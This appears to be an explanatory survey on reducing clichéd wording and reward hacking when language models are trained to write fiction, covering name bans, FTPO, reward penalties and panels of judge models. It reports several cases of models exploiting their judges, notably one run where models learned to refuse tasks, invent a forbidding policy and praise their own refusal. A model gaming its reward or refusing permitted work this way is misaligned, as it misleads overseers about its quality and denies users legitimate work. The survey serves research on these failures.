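The best direct measurement concerns character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and calculated the chance that two randomly picked characters share a name. If a name i belongs to c_i of N characters, that chance is

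Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / N(N − 1)

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 13%. This measure needs no list of suspicious names, so it also picks up new ones. The team then split it into a part from known names, which made up at least 2% of the model's characters before any remedy, and a part from all other names.

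One remedy tested was to forbid the model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt. Averaged over 19 models, the part from known names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, and the part from other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber and 42 Elara in about 200 stories. With the ban, it named 44 Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that fixed lists merely displace concentration, but in their own data the ban also reduced it. The total fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, so less than a fifth of what the ban removed came back under other names.

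The replacement names were less realistic, though. The share of characters whose names appeared in civil registries fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Ministral 3 began using Veyra often, and Qwen 3.6 did the same with Zog. Llama 3.3 70B had seldom named its characters, but with the list it named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its total rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

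These bans were prompt instructions, and a sampler or FTPO might push a model toward different names. The study included one FTPO-trained model, a version of Gemma 3 27B. With no ban in the prompt, its total was 4.4%, against 9.1% for the ordinary version. Elara dropped out of its three most common names and Flora entered with 15 uses, but Tiber was still first with 47. The ban list used in its training may never have contained Tiber, since these stories came from unusual prompts built around five pictures. When the prompt also banned 20 names, the model called 51 characters Fitzwilliam, more than the ordinary Gemma did under the same ban.

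As a welcome side effect, the FTPO-trained model also relied less on its most common sentence openings. In English, their concentration was half that of the ordinary version. The effect did not carry over to Spanish, where the most common opening was unchanged.

The study also tried a list of banned names that grows while the model writes. The model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A counter tracks the names used so far and rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more of the characters, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run. This method cut the total by 95% and held the part from new names to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. The five proposals account for most of the reduction, since asking for them without the counter already cut the total by 89%.

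Three readers, one of them the lead researcher, compared some of these stories with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. They preferred these stories' names in 6 of the 8 pairs where they reached a decision, but found the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Chance could easily explain either result.

Phrases may not behave like names, because a name can be changed without touching the rest of the sentence, while changing a phrase usually means rewriting the sentence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would lead to more "glimmer", but leave testing this to future work.

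### Related forms and respellings

The simplest replacement for a banned word is another form of the same word. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) measured this in an English-to-Czech translation system trained to avoid any words listed beside the source sentence. Only 9% of the forbidden words still appeared in their exact form, but 34% appeared when the researchers counted every grammatical form of a word as the same word. In one sentence, the system replaced the forbidden "diskusi" with the alternative spelling "diskuzi".

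Training on word stems instead of full words did not keep the forbidden words out. The difference between the exact-form count and the broader count shrank from 25 points to 17, but only because more forbidden words got through in their exact form. 39% still appeared by the broader count, and the translations got worse.

English words have far fewer forms than Czech ones, so the problem should be smaller in English fiction, but it still exists. "Flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" are all among the most common entries on the 67 models' lists, and because the Antislop software matches whole words, banning only "flickered" does not block the other two. For phrases, dropping function words helps catch some variants. "Voice barely whisper" matches "voice was barely a whisper" and "voice barely above a whisper", but not "voice hardly louder than a whisper". To catch the variants that a ban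 misses, a developer would have to count related forms and paraphrases together after the ban, as Jon and colleagues did for word forms.

Names can also return in altered form. Under the growing list, the three most common names from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. The average chance that two characters shared a name rose from 0.4% to 1.0% when Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names.

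### Habits without fixed wording

In the LitBench training run where nearly every story ended up containing "galactic", a frequency profile would have ranked that word first without anyone having to think of it beforehand. But the stories from that run also had stakes inflated to cosmic scale, and a model that can't write "galactic" can still inflate the stakes using other words.

The same goes for imagery. A model that can't say a frightened character's heart hammers against her ribs may say that her pulse throbs in her throat. If that phrase is banned too, the model may give her a cold weight in her stomach. Each replacement is less frequent than the original phrase was, but the model still describes fear as a list of bodily symptoms, and a reader of several stories will notice. Banning phrases does even less to vary plots, because villains in two stories can both repent after one speech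 without the stories sharing a phrase. A program can count some habits of rhythm, such as always ending paragraphs with a three-word sentence, but the ban lists contain only words and phrases.

A blog post, *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), describes an attempt to train out unwanted phrases without listing them. The method trains a model until its output as a whole statistically resembles the training text, which could in principle correct habits that nobody has named. The post reports a 164% gain in creativity scores over ordinary fine-tuning, but all the figures are the author's own.

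### Before, during or after reinforcement learning

Paech and colleagues report no reinforcement learning after FTPO, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues did no training at all, so neither paper can show whether reinforcement learning with a judge that overrates the old phrases would bring them back. One can still guess using the formula for exposure, which multiplies how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

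In the earlier example with invented rates, held breaths had an exposure of 0.04. If FTPO removes nine in ten before training begins, that drops to 0.004. By the rule of thumb from the mathematics runs, held breaths would then need about 900 steps to take over instead of 90. A 300-step run would end before that happened, but in a longer run FTPO would only delay it, because the judge still rewards the phrase as much as before. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also discourages the phrase's return, if that model has already been through FTPO.

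Moral endings, however, would still take over at step 60. They have no fixed wording, so FTPO would leave their exposure at 0.06.

A developer could also run the sampler during reinforcement learning, so that no draft contains a banned phrase. The judge then can't reward or penalize the phrase. Training would lower the phrase's probability only indirectly, if at all, so the phrase could reappear once the sampler is off. The loss of speed also matters more here, since reinforcement learning needs thousands of drafts.

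Applying FTPO after reinforcement learning avoids relapse, because no judge scores the model afterwards. The developer has to profile the finished model first, since a list made before reinforcement learning would miss any phrases the model picked up from the judge's rewards. This order also suits a developer who can't retrain the judge. FTPO needs little training. The recipe for Gemma 3 12B uses at most 12,000 examples and changes only the last five layers and the output layer. FTPO won't undo what the model has learned about plot or endings, so a model rewarded for sentimental epilogues will go on writing them, with fewer of the listed phrases.

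## Penalising stock phrasing, length and ornament in the reward

The sampler and FTPO leave the judge's scores as they are. A developer can instead subtract a penalty from those scores during reinforcement learning:

reward = judge score − weight × count

The penalty subtracts a set number of points from the judge's score for each listed feature in the draft, such as a stock phrase, a metaphor or a word above the length limit. A program can count these features, or a language model can check each draft against written descriptions of them. A developer can instead train a reward model on editors' corrections, so that it learns to give lower scores to whatever editors tend to cut.

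No published training run seems to have used a literal count of stock phrases in the reward for fiction, so there are no before-and-after figures for this simplest form of penalty. The GRPO arithmetic still shows what effect to expect.

### When a phrase still pays

The four drafts from the first section scored 6, 7, 8 and 7. In this example, they contain 0, 1, 3 and 2 listed phrases, respectively, and the weight is 0.5.

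| Draft | Score | Listed phrases | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

Training still makes Draft C, which has the most stock phrases, more likely and Draft A, which has none, less likely. The penalty is too small because the score rises by about 0.6 points per stock phrase across the four drafts, while the penalty subtracts only 0.5 for each.

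Draft C falls below the group's average once the weight exceeds two thirds. At a weight of 1, the rewards are 6, 6, 5 and 5, so training favours A and B. A now earns the same reward as B, although the judge scored it a point lower. If the judge was right to score A lower, the penalty is teaching the model to write weaker stories.

Now suppose the weight stays at 0.5, but C's three phrases are replaced with unlisted ones that the judge overrates just as much. C keeps its score of 8 and has the highest reward, with an advantage of 1.68, compared with 1.41 when there was no penalty. The advantage is larger because B and D still lose points for their listed phrases.

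A developer can estimate how much a phrase adds to the judge's score by scoring the same passage with and without it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of scientific prose, did this for clauses beginning with "rather than". All four reward models it tested scored a sentence higher with the clause, by more than length and tone could explain, and the increase was largest for clauses that annoyed at least one reader. People choosing between two responses also favoured the construction, so a reward model trained on such choices can learn the preference.

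The list also has to match the model's current habits. *SlopBench* (2026) searches emails, essays, chat and social media posts for seventeen classes of well-known markers, including "delve" and "tapestry". Six classes, including three of the best known, had a median score of zero in every kind of text where the benchmark scored them, so they did not distinguish the typical model from the comparison texts. Penalising such markers would remove little.

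### A habit that every draft shares

Write r for the judge's score, c for the count and w for the weight. Draft i then has the reward R_i = r_i − w·c_i. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward:

R_i − mean(R) = (r_i − mean(r)) − w · (c_i − mean(c))

If every draft contains the same number of listed phrases, c_i equals mean(c) and the last term is zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward also leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The penalty therefore has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight. If all four drafts above had three phrases each, their rewards would be 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 5.5, and their advantages would still be −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0.

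A penalty therefore doesn't remove a tic that appears in every draft. In the run where almost every story ended up containing "galactic", penalising the word late in training would have worked only in groups where at least one draft lacked it. That run used 16 drafts per prompt, so if 99% of drafts contain the word, about 15% of groups include a draft without it. At 99.9%, fewer than 2% do.

If only one of the 16 drafts in a group is clean and they are otherwise equal, standard GRPO gives it a large advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Training can therefore remove a tic that appears in almost every draft, but progress may be slow at first. It helps to introduce the penalty early, while drafts still differ. A developer could also run the Antislop sampler on a few drafts in each group, so that the others can be compared with cleaner ones.

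### Setting the size of the penalty

Penalties can also be too heavy. *RLNVR* (2025), which uses unverified real-world feedback as its reward, deducted points separately for echoing the prompt, repetition, low diversity, suspicious patterns and empty responses. These deductions could total 0.85 points, while positive rewards usually ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Any creative attempt risked several deductions at once, and the model learned to echo simple text. The team cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommends keeping their maximum total below half the typical reward. The evidence for that limit is weak, since the paper gives 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the total after the cut.

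Liao and colleagues avoid a fixed weight altogether. In RLMR, a second model checks each draft against the prompt's requirements, such as a word limit or a format. A draft that fails any of them loses δ points, and the program recalculates δ for every group so that each failing draft ends up below the average:

δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − sum of scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that fail, r_max is the highest score among the failing drafts, and γ is the desired gap below the mean, usually 0.5.

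The same formula could handle stock phrases, although the team didn't test this. Suppose a draft fails if it contains more than two listed phrases. In the example, only C fails, so δ = (32 + 2 − 28) / 3 = 2. C's reward drops from 8 to 6, half a point below the new mean of 6.5. Training then makes C less likely and B and D more likely.

If every draft fails, n − k is zero and no penalty can put them all below their own average. RLMR discards these groups, so it also fails to remove a tic that appears in every draft.

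The team compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the writing on WritingBench, a benchmark that covers fields from literature to finance. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Requirement check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
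| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR, keeping all groups | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on the writing score alone raised the training judge's scores the most, but responses grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and the model followed instructions less well. RLMR kept length under control. Most of its lead over simple averaging on WritingBench seems to come from discarding uninformative groups, since the adjustable penalty without that step gained only 0.21 points.

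Human evaluators compared outputs for 200 prompts, with ties allowed. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% of those with the averaged-reward model. The abstract's win rate of 72.75% matches neither figure. The paper doesn't count stylistic tics, so the responses may be short but full of some other habit that the writing judge overrates.

### Length

Length is the easiest exploit to measure and one of the most common. In *Writing-Zero*, a model trained against a scalar reward model wrote responses about 50% longer than those of a model trained only on example texts, and appended more than three times as much explanation and self-praise.

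A length penalty doesn't cancel out as a phrase penalty can, because drafts are almost never equally long. A penalty on every word therefore keeps favouring the shorter draft even after stories have reached a sensible length. Penalising only the words above a limit removes that preference once drafts are within the limit, and a minimum length keeps the model from gaining reward by writing stories that are too short. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives zero for completeness to any story below a set number of words.

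Length also complicates penalties on phrases. A longer story has more room for clichés, so penalising a raw count partly penalises length. Dividing the count by length partly rewards length instead. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures clichés as the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to them, which is sensible for comparing finished texts. If this measure were used as a training penalty, the model could halve the penalty by doubling the story's length without adding clichés. A judge that already overrates length would increase the reward for this padding.

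A length term can also lead to new exploits. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge, a copy of the model without this training, scored how closely each line matched the meaning and information of what the person had really said. The writing model learned to produce very long replies, ask needless questions, repeat earlier lines word for word and use parentheses to offer several replies at once. The team stopped some of the simpler tricks with filters and a length term, "but that introduced other hacks".

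The paper reports that new hacks replaced the old ones, but it doesn't name them or give their rates. Before training, the model won 36.5% of blinded comparisons with the real human lines, and the judge-trained versions won none. The judge's small size may be partly responsible, because the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which cost too much to use in training.

### Penalties that a language model applies

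A program can count "barely above a whisper", but it can't tell an apt metaphor from an overwrought one. Some developers therefore have a language model apply the penalty. POLARIS, which a later section describes, penalises overwrought language in this way. Baldo and colleagues did the same for a changing list of habits in their LitBench story run:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

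GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read every draft and answered yes or no for each penalty. A draft with ten examples of a habit therefore loses the same half point as a draft with one.

Several of the 15 penalties written for stories dealt with ornament. They covered circular dialogue that only sounds profound (step 10), worlds that serve as metaphors for human emotion (step 85) and lines from the prompt repeated as a refrain (step 90). The penalties lowered the stories' scores from the reward model, which averaged 10.93 over the last 50 steps, against 12.19 for the run without penalties.

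The system dropped a penalty whenever no draft in a sample triggered it. It introduced one for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to reintroduce it at step 45. The reward model hadn't changed, so long drafts presumably began to earn higher rewards again once the penalty was gone. Removing a penalty because the habit it targets has disappeared may therefore bring the habit back.

Penalties can also miss habits they don't explicitly cover. In the team's counselling run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties, until the system added a penalty for that opening. More than 90% of the unpenalised counselling model's replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and its replies averaged more than four each, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. But the judge that applied the penalties in training also did this counting, so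 it would miss any habit reworded to avoid the penalty. Two other judge models did confirm the benchmark gain for counselling.

### Penalties learned from expert edits

Editors remove clichés and purple prose without consulting a list, so a reward model trained on their edits can penalise faults that nobody has named. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained such models on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from a set of 1,282. Each pair contained an AI-written paragraph of fiction or non-fiction and an expert's edit of it, both scored for quality from 1 to 10. Their best model learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

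It responds to small changes. When the team applied the experts' edits to test paragraphs one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 points with each edit.

On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five collections, the model averaged 74.3%. OpenAI's o3 reached 64.3% and GPT-4o 40.9%, though both are now old models. The average conceals large differences:

| Collection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human against AI text | 99.8% |
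| Stories by people and AI | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% |
| Crowd votes on AI answers | 51.0% |

Without the first collection, the average is about 68%. Pangram, which detects AI text but does not assess quality, scored 65.0% on the whole benchmark. Much of the benchmark therefore rewards recognising machine prose, which is useful for penalising tics but less useful for judging which of two AI drafts is better.

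For the expert validation, the team had language models write 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The reward model's choice had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original draft. Across all pairs, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point.

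When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. This is discouraging for GRPO because the drafts in a group tend to be close in quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished edits, not to train a writing model. Picking the best of 20 texts exploits a judge's errors far less than training on thousands of drafts would. The reward model is probably weakest at judging prose with neither obvious faults nor merits, because it was trained mainly on AI paragraphs and their corrections. The team also noticed that it wasn't fully able to reward better human writing. They later retrained it with 180 more paragraphs, 100 by award-winning authors and 80 by creative-writing students published in literary magazines.

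In later work on literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also fine-tuned models, using authors' own books. This changes the models' writing habits without involving a judge they could exploit.

### Rewards without a judge

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, removed the judge from reinforcement learning as well. They borrowed a method from mathematics that uses a model's own confidence as the reward. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, froze a copy, and scored each new draft by the average log-probability that the copy assigned to its tokens.

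This reward can also be exploited. The team proves that, at any point in a text, the most probable next token always earns the highest reward. Stock phrases should score especially well, because after "her heart hammered against her" the word "ribs" is nearly certain. In training, the model's choices became steadily more predictable, and in the paper's examples its responses became more repetitive. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias.

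Their correction adds a bonus to each token's reward:

reward = log p + k · (1 − p)^λ · log(p / q)

Here p is the token's probability under the fine-tuned copy and q is its probability under the model before fine-tuning. The team set k to 3 and λ to 2. The ratio p/q is above 1 for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor (1 − p)² removes nearly all of the bonus when p is close to 1.

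The reward for a predictable word with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 barely changes, from −0.11 to −0.10. The reward for a less predictable word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.05 rises from −1.61 to +1.05, so this word now scores higher than the predictable one.

To test the correction, the team had three language models pick out the best sentences in a set of drafts. The confidence reward scored these slightly below the ordinary sentences, at −1.11 against −1.08. The corrected reward scored them higher, at −0.80 against −0.93. On the literature and arts part of WritingBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 after training on the confidence reward and 67.8 after training on the corrected reward.

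The evidence for these gains comes entirely from language-model judges, and the model's word choices still became less varied during training, though more slowly. The bonus may also create a new exploit, because it favours words that are common in the fine-tuning texts, whether or not they are good. If half the heroines in those texts are called Elara, the corrected reward gives the model a bonus for using that name.

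## Using several judges, changing judges and retraining them

A penalty adjusts the reward, but the rest of the reward still comes from a single judge. A developer can also score each draft with several judges, switch judges during training, or retrain the judge on the writing model's latest exploits.

### The case for a panel

The argument for a panel has three steps:

1. Different judges overrate different features.
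2. A draft earns a high reward only if every judge scores it highly.
3. An exploit therefore has to suit all the judges at once, and few features do.

The invented rates for moral endings, held breaths and letters from the dead illustrate the possible gain. Suppose three judges each wrongly reward these habits as often as the single judge did, their mistakes are independent, and a draft must satisfy all three.

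| Habit | Share of drafts | Wrongly rewarded by one judge | By all three | Exposure with one judge | Exposure with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ending | 20% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Held breath | 5% | 80% | 51% | 0.04 | 0.026 |
| Letter from the dead | 1% | 90% | 73% | 0.009 | 0.007 |

By the rule of thumb from the mathematics runs, moral endings would take over at about step 670 with the panel instead of step 60, and held breaths at about step 140 instead of step 90. A 300-step run would still end in exploitation, but through held breaths rather than moral endings. The panel works well against a habit that each judge rewards only now and then, but badly against one that nearly every judge rewards.

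Assuming that the judges' mistakes are independent is also optimistic. If all three make their mistakes on the same drafts, the panel is as easy to exploit as one judge and takes three times as much compute.

### Combining the scores

Whether a draft must satisfy every judge depends on how the program combines their scores. Here are four rules applied to a sound story and two exploits:

| Draft | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
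|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound story | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploit of two judges | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Exploit of all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean and the median both rank the 9, 9, 4 exploit above the sound story, because two high scores outweigh one low one. The minimum rejects it. So does the last rule, which penalises disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · standard deviation

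The table uses λ = 1, but a much smaller weight would also work. The standard deviation of 9, 9 and 4 is 2.36, so any λ above 0.14 scores that exploit below the sound story. When all three judges give a 9, no rule helps, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

Averaging the judges' scores stops some exploits. If only one of three judges overrates a feature and the scores are 9, 5 and 5, the story averages 6.3 and loses to a sound story with a higher average.

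The stricter rules have a drawback that matters more in fiction than in mathematics. Even human readers often disagree about a story, so a daring one can also score 9, 9 and 4. Taking the minimum rejects it along with the exploit, because their scores are identical. Over thousands of drafts, this rule favours stories that no judge scores low, and the easiest way to write those may be to avoid risks.

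Taking the minimum also requires judges with comparable scales. If one of three judges scores every story three points lower than the others, its score is nearly always the minimum, and the other two hardly matter. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this can easily happen with scalar reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two texts' scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. They added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. In GRPO, a developer could instead subtract each judge's average score for the group from its individual scores before combining the judges.

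### Do judges make different mistakes?

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the classic test of judge panels, using summaries and assistant answers. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models, which were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

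Panels with this variety picked somewhat better summaries. The team used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel from one pretraining run, and 90% with a panel from five runs. Among the rules for combining scores, the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse overall, unlike in the example above. One likely reason is noise, because the lowest of five scores often comes from whichever model happened to underrate the text.

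Reinforcement learning against the panel still produced exploits. About 8% of the assistant answers in the comparison data were in list form, but after training, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. The panel couldn't prevent either change because all its members rewarded both. The team suggests that training pushes a model toward texts unlike any in the comparison data, where all the reward models can err in the same direction.

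These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and shared an architecture and training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a more varied panel to train Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics. The panel consisted of the model itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral Nemo. Each evaluator judged whether the solution was correct without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes".

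Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities lets one low probability sharply reduce the reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 0.29. The model still learned to exploit the panel. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

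Rentschler and Roberts found that giving a single evaluator some correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, and dropped only slightly when 1% did. In fiction, human ratings of a few drafts might serve the same purpose, but they are a much less certain guide than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but not necessarily different ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A training judge, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers against a rubric, as did three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers counted an exploit whenever the training judge credited a criterion for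 the first time and all three held-out judges rejected it.

In medicine, the share of new credits that were exploits grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges credited criteria that an answer had only partly met, read claims into an answer that it did not make, or accepted a passage on roughly the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that adding a weak judge to a strong one gives little extra protection, though it doesn't prove that the two err on the same answers.

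Judges that share a rubric can also miss the same flaws. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges that used the rubric preferred its answers, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. If every judge of a story uses the same checklist, they may all miss what it leaves out, so developers should vary the judges' instructions as well as the models.

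There is also evidence of a persistent error in literary judgment. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, asked OpenAI's models to rate variations on a plain passage about a man walking down a rainy street. He added more and more film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and references to the body, until the text was almost pure nonsense, such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

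Heilig tested versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so a panel of successive GPT models would probably share this weakness. The results had not been peer reviewed, and they don't show whether other developers' models have the same preference. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, the old phrases can no longer be used to test whether the underlying weakness is gone.

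### An exploit that worked on several judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how far an exploit can transfer from one judge to others. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

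Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The team trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to bring their scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small chat models in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b scored the results without contributing to the reward.

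Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall. A larger judge delayed the exploitation, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. With the reasoning judges, both sets of scores kept rising. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sudden.

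The judges' accuracy before training did not predict this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Diverge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Diverge |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Diverge |
| 4B, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Both rise |
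| 8B, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Both rise |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard best, yet models still learned to exploit it.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the task, invent a policy that forbade it and append a note praising the refusal. A developer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that imitation had solved the problem. gpt-oss-120b still gave such responses high scores after the team rewrote its instructions several times, including adding rules against this trick.

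The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the exploiting version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts against Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Another version of the Llama model, trained with a judge that compares drafts in pairs, reached 90.8% with a similar exploit. The models that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower, so the result depends partly on the writing model.

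The small Qwen3 judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would therefore probably each have given this exploit a score close to 9 if they had been used as a panel. The three judges are related, however, because the Qwen3 judge learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. All three date from 2025, and a panel of current models from several developers might have rejected the responses. A person would have spotted the trick immediately, and even a simple program could check that a response contains a story. Ornate prose is harder to catch because the response is still a story and some readers like the style.

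Judges for a panel should come from different developers, but a developer also has to check that they differ in the errors that matter. It can do this by having every candidate judge score the same passages with and without a suspected habit, such as characters holding their breath. If the habit raises the score on every judge, no way of combining those scores will remove it, and a penalty or a retrained judge is a better remedy.

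### Drawing one judge at random

Scoring with a panel of three judges takes three times as much compute as scoring with one. To avoid this, a developer could draw one judge at random for each group of drafts. All the drafts in a group need the same judge, or those scored by a lenient judge would gain an undeserved advantage.

Let r_ij be judge j's score for draft i, and m_j that judge's average for the group. In the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the advantage is r_ij − m_j. With J equally likely judges, the expected advantage is

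(1/J) · Σ_j (r_ij − m_j)

This is draft i's average score minus the group's average score, both taken over all the judges. Averaging the panel's scores gives exactly the same advantage.

Suppose the drafts with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 9, 9, 4 form a group of two, and the second is the exploit. The first two judges each give the exploit an advantage of 1, and the third gives it −1.5, so its expected advantage under random rotation is 0.17. Averaging the panel's scores gives the same advantage, because the exploit's mean is 7.33 and the group's is 7.17. Random rotation therefore favours the same exploit as averaging does. It needs a third as many judge calls as the full panel, but training is noisier and no more robust than with averaging. Rotation also can't reproduce the minimum, because the three judges never all score the same draft.

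Standard GRPO can make random rotation less robust than averaging. In a group of two drafts, dividing by the standard deviation turns each judge's scores into 1 for the draft it prefers and −1 for the other, however large the gap. Suppose the third judge gives the exploit a 1 instead of a 4. The panel's mean is now 6.3, so training on the average makes the exploit less likely. Under random rotation, the exploit still gets 1 from two judges and −1 from the third, so training makes it more likely. In larger groups with varied scores, a very low score counts for somewhat more. A developer who draws judges at random should still consider using the variant that only subtracts the mean.

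### Changing judges in phases

Judges can also alternate in longer blocks, such as 100 steps with judge A and then 100 with judge B. The writing model then has time to adapt to each judge, and the last judge has the final influence on its habits, so this is not equivalent to averaging the judges.

Suppose judge A overrates drafts in which characters hold their breath, and 60% of drafts include this when judge B takes over. If B scores those drafts below the others, held breaths become rarer. If B scores drafts the same with or without them, they are likely to stay. If every draft already contains them, neither B nor a penalty can reduce them.

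A's errors haven't changed, so a habit that the model unlearned under B can come back if the model trains under A for long enough. The rarer the habit has become, the longer this takes. By the earlier estimates, held breaths take over after about 90 steps under A if B only brings them back down to their original 5% of drafts, and after about 900 if B cuts them to 0.5%. Short phases under A and long ones under B would therefore keep held breaths down, but long phases under B also give the model more time to learn B's exploits.

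No controlled test of rotating judges, either randomly or in phases, seems to have been published for fiction training. In a run by Baldo and colleagues, the reward model stayed the same but the penalties evolved, and the system had to restore its penalty for excessive length soon after dropping it. If changing judges works like removing a penalty, old exploits could return quickly.

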